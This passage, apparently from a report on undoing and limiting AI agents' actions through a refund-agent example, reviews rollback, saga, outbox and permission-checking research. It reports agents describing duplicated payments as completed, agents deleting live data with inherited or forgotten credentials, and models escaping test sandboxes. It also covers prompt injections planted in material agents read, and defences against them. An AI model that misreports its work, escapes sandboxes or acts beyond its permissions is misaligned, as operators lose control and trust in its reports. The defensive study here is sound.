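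### Do the classes reduce the number of approvals?

A company that knows which actions it can undo might hope to interrupt its staff less often. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by counting how often different rules would have stopped an agent to ask a person. They used recordings of 2,158 runs from two public tests of agents, AgentDojo and τ²-bench, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material that the agent read.

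| Rule | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Ask by class, with a session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with saved copies of private files | 1,903 | 29 |
| Ask by class, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

Once the agent has read data, the session guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the company has approved the destination. It stopped 11 more attack actions than the rule of asking before every change, but all 11 depended on treating a web visit as a possible leak.

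The classes also eliminated almost no approval requests, because the software required approval for anything compensable or worse, which covered nearly every change these agents made. In the 456 ordinary retail runs, both rules produced 776 approval requests, or 1.7 per run. At that rate, the refund agent's 2,000 daily requests would lead to about 3,400 approval requests a day. Saved copies eliminated only one approval request in the ordinary runs, because only one file change met the conditions for restoring it.

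The suggested policy allows a budget for compensable actions, but the replay didn't test one. If the retailer approved all refunds under $100 in advance, its staff would see far fewer requests, though nobody has measured how that would affect errors. Recordings also can't show what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done after a refusal. The attack results leave out 18 of the 47 successful attacks because the researchers couldn't tell which action had carried them out.

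### When an undo destroys later work

The study's most useful experiment tested what happens when someone else makes a change after an agent's mistake but before the mistake is undone. An agent edited a text file, and in some trials a colleague then edited it too. The researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file.

Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text, but it erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had done some. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. Otherwise, it kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place.

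A three-way merge did better. It compares the original, the agent's version and the current file to work out who made each change. When the colleague had edited a different paragraph, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four cases. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged so a person could decide.

The same problem affects the stock record. Suppose the retailer has 41 shirts and the agent records one more that never arrived, so the record shows 42. A customer then buys a shirt, leaving 41 on the record and 40 on the shelf. Restoring the saved count of 41 would hide the sale. Subtracting the agent's one shirt from the current record gives 40, which matches the shelf.

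The researchers had an agent save a version of a project in Git, a program for tracking versions of code, and then undid the save with a command that steps back by one version. This failed in two cases, although the draft label had called the tool restorable. If a colleague had saved another version in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, but the colleague's file survived on disk. If the agent had saved its version halfway through combining two lines of work, the files came back, but Git lost its record that the combination was under way.

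In the database engine SQLite, the researchers undid the creation of a table by deleting it. This returned the database to its earlier state but also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table. If the table used one automatic numbering option, the deletion also left behind an empty internal table. Comparing the database with its earlier state would not have revealed the lost row, so a test of any undo should include a change that somebody else makes between the original action and the undo.

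By contrast, the researchers could sometimes reverse SQLite changes made with a tool they had labelled irreversible. They saved the old values first and restored them only where the agent's values were still in place, so later changes to the same row were kept. This worked even after other rows had changed. A tool's label is therefore reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold in that setting.

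Waghmare and Sufi used a handful of artificial files and databases, and their own scripts carried out the recoveries. The edits were always made one after another, so the results don't cover two people working at once. But a few cases are enough to disprove a claim that an undo always works.

### Searching for an undo before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for an undo sequence before it lets an agent change anything. A person first records whether and how each tool's effects can be reversed. Another tool may reverse them exactly or compensate for them with some loss, or they may be reversible only under some condition. Other tools use something up permanently or affect the outside world.

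POLAR turns these entries into scores between 0 and 1. An exact reverse scores w, the person's confidence in the entry, and so does a conditional reverse while its condition holds. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss). Using something up or affecting the outside world scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if it finds no sequence that scores at least 0.80. For example, if the retailer listed charging the customer again as compensation for a refund, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and POLAR would block the refund. POLAR doesn't test the undo, so even a high score is a prediction based on what the person wrote.

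Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had done best without POLAR got worse. In the shop, five of the six models scored lower. The average there for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

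POLAR often blocked the shop's agents from returning or exchanging delivered items because it classified these actions as effects on the outside world. Customers have good reasons to ask for both, and the same rules would block much of the work the retailer uses a refund agent for.

The airline gains may come from keeping a weak agent from making changes, rather than from the search for an undo. In separate runs with one model, the full system raised the average score by 0.080. A version that accepted only exact reverses, of which the airline had none, refused almost every change and raised the score by 0.087. Nobody labelled the 1,745 refused calls as harmful or harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether POLAR prevented any damage.

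### Reversible errors can still be serious

Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility as separate from severity, because a mistake may hurt people before an organisation can compensate for it. Suppose the retailer mistakenly charges a customer $60 the day before rent is due. The rent payment fails, the bank adds a fee and the landlord sends a warning. A week later, the retailer returns the $60 and records the error as fully repaired. Robodebt's refunds likewise could not undo the psychiatric illness that some families suffered.

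Canonaco and colleagues' recovery budget might not capture this harm. It adds up the costs of the actions that restore the earlier state, so a retailer that entered only its own fees and staff time would rate the wrong $60 charge as cheap to undo. A class also describes only a single call, so it doesn't reflect the total work of undoing many. Each of the 800 wrong clearance refunds was compensable, but correcting them all would take 200 hours.

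Severity alone is not enough either. In the replay, asking only before high-severity actions cut approval requests in ordinary runs by 43% compared with asking before every change, but it stopped nine of the 29 attack actions instead of 18. The retailer would do better to rate each action on both severity and reversibility. It could then let the agent send a routine confirmation email without approval, even though nobody can recall it. It could still require a person's approval before the agent charges a customer's card, even though the retailer can refund the charge.

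## How is rollback built into a system that acts?

Most methods for undoing computer actions long predate AI agents. Engineers save copies of data, group changes so that all of them take effect or none do, pair each step with another that offsets it, and hold back outgoing actions until the whole task has passed a check. Agents complicate all these methods because an agent chooses its steps as it goes and may choose differently on a retry.

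### Copies and delayed deletions

Restoring a snapshot, a copy of a system's data at one moment, erases any later work, so the retailer should copy its stock database often. With hourly copies, it would lose at most an hour of sales records. Soft deletes, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, avoid this loss because cancelling one reverses only the deletion, but they don't help when an agent overwrites a number instead of deleting it.

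*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes a checkpoint every time the model makes a decision. Each checkpoint saves the agent's context (the text it is working from) and the files in its working folder. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The software then restores that checkpoint and adds the note, so the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

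In one test, an agent had to repair an astronomy software library and produce a catalogue without changing six deliberately malformed test files. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

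Across 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it carried on after mistakes and 87.8% with AgentRewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing test of command-line work, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues adapted the 82 tasks themselves, and many involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, so the smaller gain may better indicate what to expect on other work.

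In another test, restoring the agent's context without restoring its files lowered success to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. An agent does worse when it has forgotten its changes but still has to work among them than when it remembers them. This matters for payments and emails because AgentRewind restores only the working folder and can't undo calls to outside services. If the refund agent rewinds past a payment, it forgets the payment, but the customer still has the money.

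An agent that can undo its work can also do so by mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake, and found that they often damaged correct work. In tests with two models, this over-correction fell by about 72% when software withheld destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed a second time. A written instruction to find evidence before acting reduced it by about 69%. By contrast, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool and asks only for a concrete reason. That may be enough for an agent experimenting with its own files, but the refund agent should need stronger grounds before it reverses a payment.

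### All or nothing

A database transaction groups several commands so that they all take effect or none do. The changes become durable and visible to others at the commit, and until then the database can discard them. If the refund agent's software updates the stock count and the retailer's own list of refunds in one transaction and crashes halfway through, the database discards the half-finished work.

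Database engineers sum up the guarantees of a transaction as ACID. Atomicity means that either all of the transaction's changes take effect or none do. Consistency means that the data still obeys its rules afterwards, such as that stock can't fall below zero. Isolation means that transactions running at the same time don't interfere with each other, and durability means that committed changes survive a crash.

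These guarantees normally cover only one database. A method called two-phase commit extends them to several systems by having each one confirm that it can commit before telling them all to go ahead. Chang and Geng (2025) point out in *SagaLLM* that this adds coordination work and can leave the systems blocked while the outcome is uncertain. A bank is unlikely to keep its records locked while a retailer's agent decides what to do, and email has no such confirmation step.

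*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the all-or-nothing idea to cloud services, where an attempted repair can make an outage worse. The system has separate agents to detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and undo failed repairs. Before each repair, it records the state of the service. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. Afterwards the system calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of the active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. The changes stay unless the score has risen or the service has crashed, in which case the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.

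Despite its name, the undo agent just works through a list mechanically. This is possible because the rest of the system blocks any command that has no known undo. It also turns file deletions into moves to a backup disk, a form of soft delete.

From these rules, Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that a completed or cancelled repair never leaves the severity score higher than at the start. The proof assumes the undo works perfectly, and it covers the score only between repairs, not during them. In one of their examples, a faulty upgrade raises the score from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Other agents never see the 30, but customers would have a worse outage until the undo finished.

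With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 simulated faults in one set and 9 of 18 in another. The best competing agent fixed 6 of the 13 and 9.2% of the second set. The first set shows how much the undo contributed:

| Version of STRATUS | Faults fixed, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 |
| Several attempts, undoing each failure first | 9 |

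Retrying helped STRATUS little until it could undo its previous attempt. The full version took about 13.5 minutes per fault, compared with under four minutes for the best competitor. The second set of problems is weaker evidence because in eight of them the simulated fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the broken part, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not work on real faults.

### Sagas

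The refund task involves the retailer's database, a payment company and the customer's inbox, so no single transaction can cover it. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a method for such long tasks in *Sagas* (1987). A saga splits the task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ that each commit separately, and gives each step a compensating step C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁. Tⱼ needs no compensation because each step either completes or changes nothing.

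Suppose a customer claims to have returned a $60 jacket. The refund agent adds the jacket to the stock record, pays the customer, sends an email and tries to close the request. The closing step checks the warehouse scan and fails because the scan shows that the parcel was empty.

| Step | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Adds one jacket to the stock record | The count rises from 12 to 13 |
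| T₂ | Pays the refund | The customer receives $60 |
| T₃ | Emails the customer | The customer reads that the refund is complete |
| T₄ | Tries to close the request | The step fails because the parcel was empty |
| C₃ | Emails a correction | The customer has now read two contradictory emails |
| C₂ | Charges the card $60 | If the bank accepts it, the statement shows a refund and a new charge |
| C₁ | Subtracts one jacket | The count returns to 12 |

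Only the stock record returns to its earlier state. Sagas also give up isolation, so a shopper may buy the thirteenth jacket before C₁ removes it.

The retailer could avoid nearly all of this by checking the warehouse scan first. The task would then fail before the agent had paid or written to anyone. In general, a saga should start with the steps most likely to fail and end with the ones hardest to undo. An agent that plans its own steps may not follow this order, so the retailer's software should enforce it.

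SagaLLM adapts sagas to groups of AI agents. Chang and Geng's main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with two flights, two hotels and a train. If the last flight is unavailable, the system cancels the earlier bookings in reverse order, paying any cancellation fees, and replans the affected part of the trip. It saves the details it needs, such as booking references and cancellation deadlines, outside the language model, and also records which bookings depend on which others. According to Kang and colleagues, a language model writes the compensating steps when the system draws up the plan. The retailer would need to test these steps in advance, because otherwise it might not discover a mistake until a refund had gone wrong.

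In March 2025 Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM and four ordinary language models on four planning problems. In one, friends had to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. an accident tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver set off for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of what has already happened might cancel the wrong booking or forget to cancel one, so it makes sense to keep the list of completed steps outside the model.

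The tests provide little evidence of how well SagaLLM's compensation works. They involved schedules with no real bookings to cancel, and Chang and Geng give examples instead of success rates. Chang and Geng also write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but they report that OpenAI's o1 produced a workable plan that got everyone to the wedding on time.

### When compensation fails

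Wang and colleagues note that compensation can fail. The bank may decline the $60 charge because the customer has cancelled the card. Or the charge may succeed but its confirmation get lost, so the software charges the card again and takes $120 in total. For this reason, a post on the blog tianpan.co recommends making every compensating step safe to repeat.

Retrying the charge won't help if the card no longer exists. The saga then stops partway, with the stock record corrected but the $60 still uncollected. The retailer's software should put the failed charge on a list that a named employee works through, and mark the case as unfinished until that employee resolves it. Otherwise the accounts may show the rollback as complete when it isn't.

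*Planarian* (2026) combines several of these methods. It takes snapshots of an agent's local state, records compensating actions for changes to remote systems, and runs those actions during a rollback. Its remaining weakness, according to Wang and colleagues' comparison of recovery systems, is that the compensating actions must exist and succeed.

### Holding back payments and messages

An organisation can avoid much of this compensation by delaying external effects until it has checked the whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this by sitting between an agent and its tools. The software handles each task in three phases.

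During preparation, Cordon lets the agent change a shadow copy of its files. The changes look real to the agent, but nobody else can see them. Payments, messages and other outgoing actions go into a queue called the outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each file change or outgoing action depends on.

Cordon then validates the task as a whole. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password, summarises the log and posts the summary to a staff chat. Each step looks reasonable, but Cordon can see from the record that the message came from a file containing a secret, so it can stop the message even if the password no longer appears in it word for word.

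If the task passes, Cordon commits it by copying the changes to the real files and releasing the outgoing actions. If it fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels everything in the outbox. Before it commits, Cordon records what it is about to change and send, so that it can work out what to do after a crash. It doesn't resend an action that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

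Under Cordon, the refund agent's mistaken $90 payment for one returned $30 shirt would wait in the outbox with the email, while the stock change stayed in the shadow copy. A check could compare the payment with the warehouse scan and cancel the whole task before the customer heard anything. The retailer would have to add that check itself, because Cordon's own rules cover matters such as leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and approvals reused for a different action. If no rule catches the mistake, Cordon releases the payment and the retailer has to charge the customer again.

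Delaying an action also prevents the agent from using its result in later steps. If the email has to quote the payment's reference number, the retailer must either send the email as a separate task after the payment or have ordinary software fill in the number later.

### How well did Cordon do?

Chen, Dong and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a risky action, such as changing a sensitive file, sending out a secret or deleting many files. They ran the workflows with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

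| Protection | Stopped before taking effect | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapted versions of existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the deletion workflows, a clean-up command affected only the folder where the agent had permission to work, so a defence that checked only the location would have allowed it. Cordon first applied the deletions to the shadow copy, counted them and stopped the task because there were too many.

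A perfect score on tests written by a system's own designers shows that the system catches the problems they had in mind, but not how many others it would miss. Even if the 45 workflows were a random sample of risky tasks, a system that misses about one in 15 could still get a perfect score. The researchers also adapted the competing defences themselves, so the 14 isn't a fair score for any particular product.

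All 45 workflows were risky, so software that blocked everything would also have scored 45. The researchers therefore ran ordinary tasks from two existing tests. With Cordon, the agent's score rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and stayed at 100% on a selection of tasks from Terminal-Bench. These results suggest Cordon doesn't block much legitimate work, though they come from only part of each test.

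When the test automatically approved every risky action, Cordon added an average of 5.8 seconds, or about 23%, to each of the 45 workflows. Waiting for a busy employee to approve the actions would take much longer. When the test rejected every risky action, the workflows finished slightly sooner than without Cordon because the agent stopped early.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't reverse the payments it has made since. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $60 and then crashes. The software restores a checkpoint from just before the payment, so the agent has no record of paying and pays again.

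Programmers normally prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique label on each request. If the payment company receives the same label twice, it returns the result of the first request instead of paying again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can fail with a language model. Ordinary software sends an identical request when it retries, but an agent restored from a checkpoint writes the request again and may create a new label, which makes the payment company treat it as a new refund. In a small test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten runs that didn't.

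Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems in all 12 of the widely used agent frameworks and coding assistants they examined. CrewAI users reported duplicate emails, and users of n8n, a tool for automating workflows, reported repeated charges. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding an agent doesn't undo its external effects. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. The survey counts reports, so it doesn't show how often duplicates occur or which framework is worst.

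As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent's memory. After a restore, a second language model compares each new action with the log. If the agent tries to repeat a payment, ACRFence returns the recorded result instead of paying again. If the amount or recipient has changed, it blocks the action until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a case. It might, for example, mistake a second genuine $60 refund to the same customer for a duplicate.

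More simply, the retailer's own software could create the key from the request number and the returned item. A restored agent would then send the same key even if it worded the request differently, and two genuine refunds would have different keys.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends both checking whether an action has already succeeded before retrying it and using an idempotency key. The retailer needs both because a slow payment might go through just after the check finds no payment.

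Newer models are much better at checking for themselves. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested what agents do when an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost. The most capable models, when told to act exactly once, duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, while weaker models did so in 18%. If one of the retailer's 1,000 daily payments lost its confirmation each day, a weaker model would pay somebody twice about every six days, and a leading one about every 200 days.

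The surrounding software can undo this good behaviour. When it automatically retried failed requests without telling the model, the share of tasks in which the action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Duplicates disappeared when every tool accepted keys. The retailer also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, because agents that caused one still described the task as completed in 90% of cases.

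### Several agents, one set of data

Two copies of an agent can make a mistake together that neither would make alone. Suppose a customer asks for the same refund by email and by chat, and a different copy of the refund agent handles each message. Each copy looks up the order, sees that nobody has paid a refund, and pays $60.

STRATUS prevents this kind of conflict by letting only one agent make changes at a time. If the retailer did the same and each request took a minute, its 2,000 daily requests would need 33 hours. The retailer would do better to lock only the order in question, so that the copy handling the chat waits until the copy handling the email has finished.

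Locks work less well when nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) notes that agents often discover what they need during a task. It adds that agents can interfere with each other through shared instructions, memories and spending limits as well as through data. The paper's design gives agents separate versions of the workspace and checks for conflicts before accepting changes. In the refund example, the second copy would fail this check because the order would by then show a refund. The payment has to wait for the check, or the customer will already have the money.

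Sun and colleagues report that their full system performed 10.6% better than leading agents on data-analysis tests. That figure reflects several features together, so it doesn't show how many conflicts the separation of agents prevented.

Undoing one agent's work can also damage another's. In one report that Zheng and colleagues collected, the undo function in Cursor, the coding tool PocketOS used, also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

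### Testing the way back

A backup that has never been tested with a full recovery may be useless, as the Swedish broadcaster TV4 discovered when it lost a finished season. Chen, Dong and colleagues went further than checking that the files exist. They undid a failed task and then saw whether work could continue. They ran five failed tasks three times each and compared Cordon with Git commands.

| Method | Median time to undo | Median differences left in the files | Runs in which work could continue |
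|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 milliseconds | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git, restoring tracked files | 10.99 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git, also removing stray files | 21.74 milliseconds | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The last row shows why the extra test matters. The median run had no leftover differences, but work couldn't continue in three runs because Git had not restored a file's permissions. A retailer could run a similar test by restoring last night's backup to a spare system and processing a dummy refund there.

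Cordon's undo step took 4.17 milliseconds because Cordon had done most of the work beforehand and only had to discard a shadow copy. The failed task, the undo and the follow-up check together took about 179 milliseconds. Neither figure measures how long it takes to recover a payment that has already gone out.

Few researchers have worked on that harder problem. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works, mostly about agents that keep information between tasks, and found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information but only 27 offered any form of rollback. Some of those 27 only correct an agent's own memory or reverse a half-finished task. Undoing an external effect, such as a payment, was rarer still. The survey covers published research, so it may miss rollback systems that companies have built.

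Evidence from live use is also limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found that evidence for practices such as rollback in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It identified only one study of agent applications in production.

### Reversing a transaction with another organisation

Once money or goods have reached another organisation, getting them back requires its agreement or a rule that both sides accepted beforehand. American stock exchanges have such rules for "clearly erroneous" trades, and their history shows why it helps to agree on the terms in advance.

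In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, some shares briefly traded at absurd prices. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash, but they chose that threshold afterwards, so anyone who traded during the crash had to wait to learn which trades would stand. In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades. For an error affecting a few stocks, the price had to be off by at least 3% to 10%, depending on the share price. For an event affecting more than 20 stocks, the minimum was 30%.

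Knight Capital's fault in August 2012 affected well over 100 stocks, so the 30% threshold applied. If a share had been trading at $10, the New York Stock Exchange could cancel a purchase at $13.10 but not one at $12.90. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the losses on the rest, although everyone knew by then that its software had malfunctioned.

This was hard on Knight but protected the people who had traded with it. Someone who sold shares to Knight at 10:00 might have spent the money on other shares by 10:05. Cancelling the first sale would have returned their shares but left them without the money for the second purchase. Every reversal moves some of the harm from a mistake to people who didn't make it, and that harm grows as they make more decisions that depend on the original trade.

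The retailer could set similar terms for its refunds. Where the law allows, it could tell customers that it may reclaim a mistaken refund within seven days if the error is more than $20. Customers would then know when a refund was final, and the retailer would have a deadline for finding its agent's mistakes.

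## How can permissions and limits cap the damage in advance?

Limits set before the agent starts work determine how much can go wrong before anyone notices, and so how much rollback and compensation have to repair. For example, if the retailer's agent cannot pay a refund, the retailer never has to reclaim it.

The retailer could write "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions. The model would usually follow them, but it might apply the limit to each item, or try to refund $400 because a customer writes that a manager approved it. If the payment system rejects every refund above $100, neither mistake matters, because the customer's message can't change the payment system's limit. PocketOS had written safety rules, but they didn't stop its agent from deleting a volume, because the agent had a token that allowed the deletion.

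Limits outside the model can fail too. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, through a previously unknown software flaw. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got out through an internet connection that its test environment was never meant to have. The second kind of failure is more likely for a retailer, where an agent could still use a permission that nobody remembers granting.

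### Least privilege for the refund agent

The rule of least privilege comes from a list of security principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975, when the actors in question were users and programs. For the refund agent, it might lead to these permissions:

| Step | Allow | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | This customer's messages and orders | Other customers' records |
| Pay | Refunds to the card that paid for the order, up to the amount paid | Payments to any other account; new charges |
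| Email | A fixed template, sent to the address on the order | Free text; other addresses |
| Update stock | Adding items that the warehouse has scanned | Setting the count directly; deleting records |

The second row does the most to limit fraud. A customer who tricks the agent can still get an undeserved refund, but can't get more than the order cost or send the money to a stranger's account.

Least privilege can't remove the power that the job requires. An agent that pays refunds can pay the wrong ones, just as the agents in Kaya and colleagues' database experiment could still destroy rows in tables they had permission to edit. The retailer has to control that power by checking the details of each call or limiting the total.

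### An identity of its own

When Amazon's Kiro deleted a live environment, it was reportedly using permissions inherited from the engineer who ran it. An engineer needs broad permissions for varied work, but an agent usually has one task at a time. If the agent has its own account, the retailer can give it fewer permissions, tell from the records which actions it took, and disable it without locking out an employee.

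A separate account isn't enough when agents pass work to one another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* points out that existing permission systems typically check only the most recent caller. It proposes checking the whole chain, so that the last agent may use only unexpired permissions held by every person and agent in it. Passing work along can therefore remove permissions but never add them.

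Suppose the head of customer service can refund up to $1,000. She lets a planning agent refund up to $200, and the planning agent hands one order to a payment agent with a limit of $100. The payment agent's account also has permission to edit customer addresses, left over from an earlier project. Under the chain rule, the payment agent can refund up to $100 but can't edit addresses, because the planning agent never had that permission to pass on.

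This also addresses what security researchers call the confused deputy, a program that someone with little authority persuades to misuse its greater authority. A refund agent could easily become one, because it reads requests from people who want money. In tests of the paper's permission-checking software, the software reduced authority correctly every time and made each decision in a few millionths of a second. The paper leaves a full test with working agents to later research, so how much legitimate work the software would block is unknown.

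### Credentials that expire

A credential can be limited by time as well as by action. Instead of a permanent payment key, the retailer could give the agent a token that works once, for order 58213, for up to $90, within the next ten minutes. If that token were forgotten in a file, it would be useless the next day, unlike the one PocketOS's agent found.

The service that issues these tokens should look up the order itself and set the maximum amount based on what the customer paid. If the agent could get a token for any order and any amount, the tokens would not limit what it could do.

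Because the keys expire quickly, refunds stop within ten minutes if the service that issues them goes down. Staff who have been through an outage like this may be tempted to keep a permanent key in reserve, which brings back the risk that short lifetimes were meant to reduce.

### Separate authority over backups

The agent's account should have no direct or indirect power over the backups of the data it changes. An agent that can't delete a backup can still get rid of it if it can shorten the retention period from 30 days to zero.

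If the stock server uses its own credential to send backups to storage, anyone who controls the server may be able to overwrite the old copies. It is safer for a separate backup system to log in to the stock server with read-only access and fetch the data. Some storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents everyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a copy before a set date. A lock would protect the retailer from its own administrators' mistakes as well as the agent's, but it would also prevent them from erasing a customer's details early, even if the customer had a legal right to that. Short retention periods reduce this conflict.

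### Checking each tool call

A permission usually covers a type of action, such as paying refunds. To reject one particular refund, the retailer needs software that checks the values in each call. *Progent* (2025) is a well-known design for such software. A developer wraps the agent's tools in it or routes the agent's traffic through it, so the agent itself needs little change. According to the review in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions and specify what happens after a refusal.

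Rules of this type for the refund agent might be:

| Tool call | Allow if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Issue refund | The amount is at most $100 and no more than the price of the items the warehouse scanned | Send the case to a clerk |
| Send email | The address matches the order | Refuse and tell the agent why |
| Add stock | The quantity matches the warehouse scan | Refuse and tell the agent why |
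| Anything else | Never | Refuse and record the attempt |

The first rule would have stopped the $90 refund for one returned $30 shirt. It wouldn't have stopped the clearance mistake unless someone had thought to add a condition about clearance items. The retailer should probably write such a condition for every policy that fits in a line of code, but it needs a language model because some refund decisions can't be written this way.

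The review gives the same warning about Progent, whose guarantees depend on handwritten rules being correct and complete. People make mistakes when writing these rules, although Progent includes tools that check for invalid or overlapping conditions. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it would not catch a false promise in a chat reply.

Progent can have a language model write the rules for each request instead. A model can also revise them during a task, when a tool call's result shows that the agent needs another permission. This saves work but partly defeats the purpose of keeping the rules outside the model. The review notes that an attacker's instructions in a document the agent reads may cause the update to loosen the restrictions. A retailer could avoid this by letting automatic updates only tighten rules and requiring a person to loosen them.

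CaMeL, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* describes as a close relative of its own approach, handles the attacker's document differently. It plans the agent's actions from the user's trusted request alone, before the agent reads anything else, so text the agent reads later can't change the plan. Its developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. A retailer might accept the lower completion rate in exchange for that guarantee. But the refund agent's request comes from the customer, the person most likely to be lying, so the retailer would have to treat its own policy as the trusted text and the customer's message as data.

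Rules that check one call at a time also miss harmful combinations, such as reading a customer's file and then emailing a supplier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* therefore has the software consider what the agent has already done during the session, as Cordon does. It also lets the software do more than allow or block a call. The software could pause the task, pass it to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, correct a value, wait for some condition or reverse a completed step. For the shirt refund, it could change $90 to $30 and let the payment go ahead.

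### Caps on amounts and speed

Even if each refund passes its checks, the total may be wrong. The retailer normally pays out $60,000 a day, so it might set a daily cap of $75,000 to leave room for busy days. The payment system should count refunds across all copies of the agent, because ten copies with separate $75,000 caps could pay out $750,000 a day.

Suppose a fault makes the agent pay $60 refunds ten times a second. If the fault began at midnight, the agent would reach the daily cap in just over two minutes, and the retailer would lose $75,000. If it began late in the evening, after $60,000 of proper refunds, the cap would stop the agent after another $15,000. Either way, the agent should stay off until a person restarts it, because the cap resets at midnight and would allow another $75,000 of refunds.

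With a rate limit of five payments a minute, the same fault would take more than four hours to pay out $75,000, which gives staff a reasonable chance to notice. The limit would seldom affect normal work, since the agent makes a payment every minute and a half on average, and a customer whose refund is delayed by the limit only waits another minute.

The retailer also needs smaller caps. A maximum for each refund catches a misplaced decimal point, and a maximum for each order catches most duplicate payments. The order cap also stops the agent from splitting a $400 refund into four parts to get around the refund cap.

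For agents that repair systems rather than make payments, the number of attempts matters more. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warned that an agent can make a wrong decision and then take further actions based on it that make the situation worse. A limit of three restarts an hour would interrupt such a sequence, regardless of how the agent had diagnosed the fault.

### What the caps miss

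The clearance mistake raises daily payouts from $60,000 to $64,800, far below the cap. It could run for years without triggering it.

Lowering the cap doesn't help much. If requests are independent and individual refunds vary by about as much as their average, the daily total has a standard deviation of about $2,300. A cap of $64,000 would then often catch the clearance mistake on its first day, but it would also stop the agent on about one ordinary day in 23. Real refunds vary more than this because of sales, holidays and bad batches of shirts, so the agent might hit that cap every afternoon in the first week of January.

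Caps can also be slow to stop large errors. If the agent started to approve every request, payouts would double to $120,000 a day, or $5,000 an hour. The $75,000 daily cap would stop the agent after 15 hours, and half of that money would have gone to people who weren't owed it. Comparing each hour's payouts with those from the same hour in previous weeks would reveal the problem much sooner.

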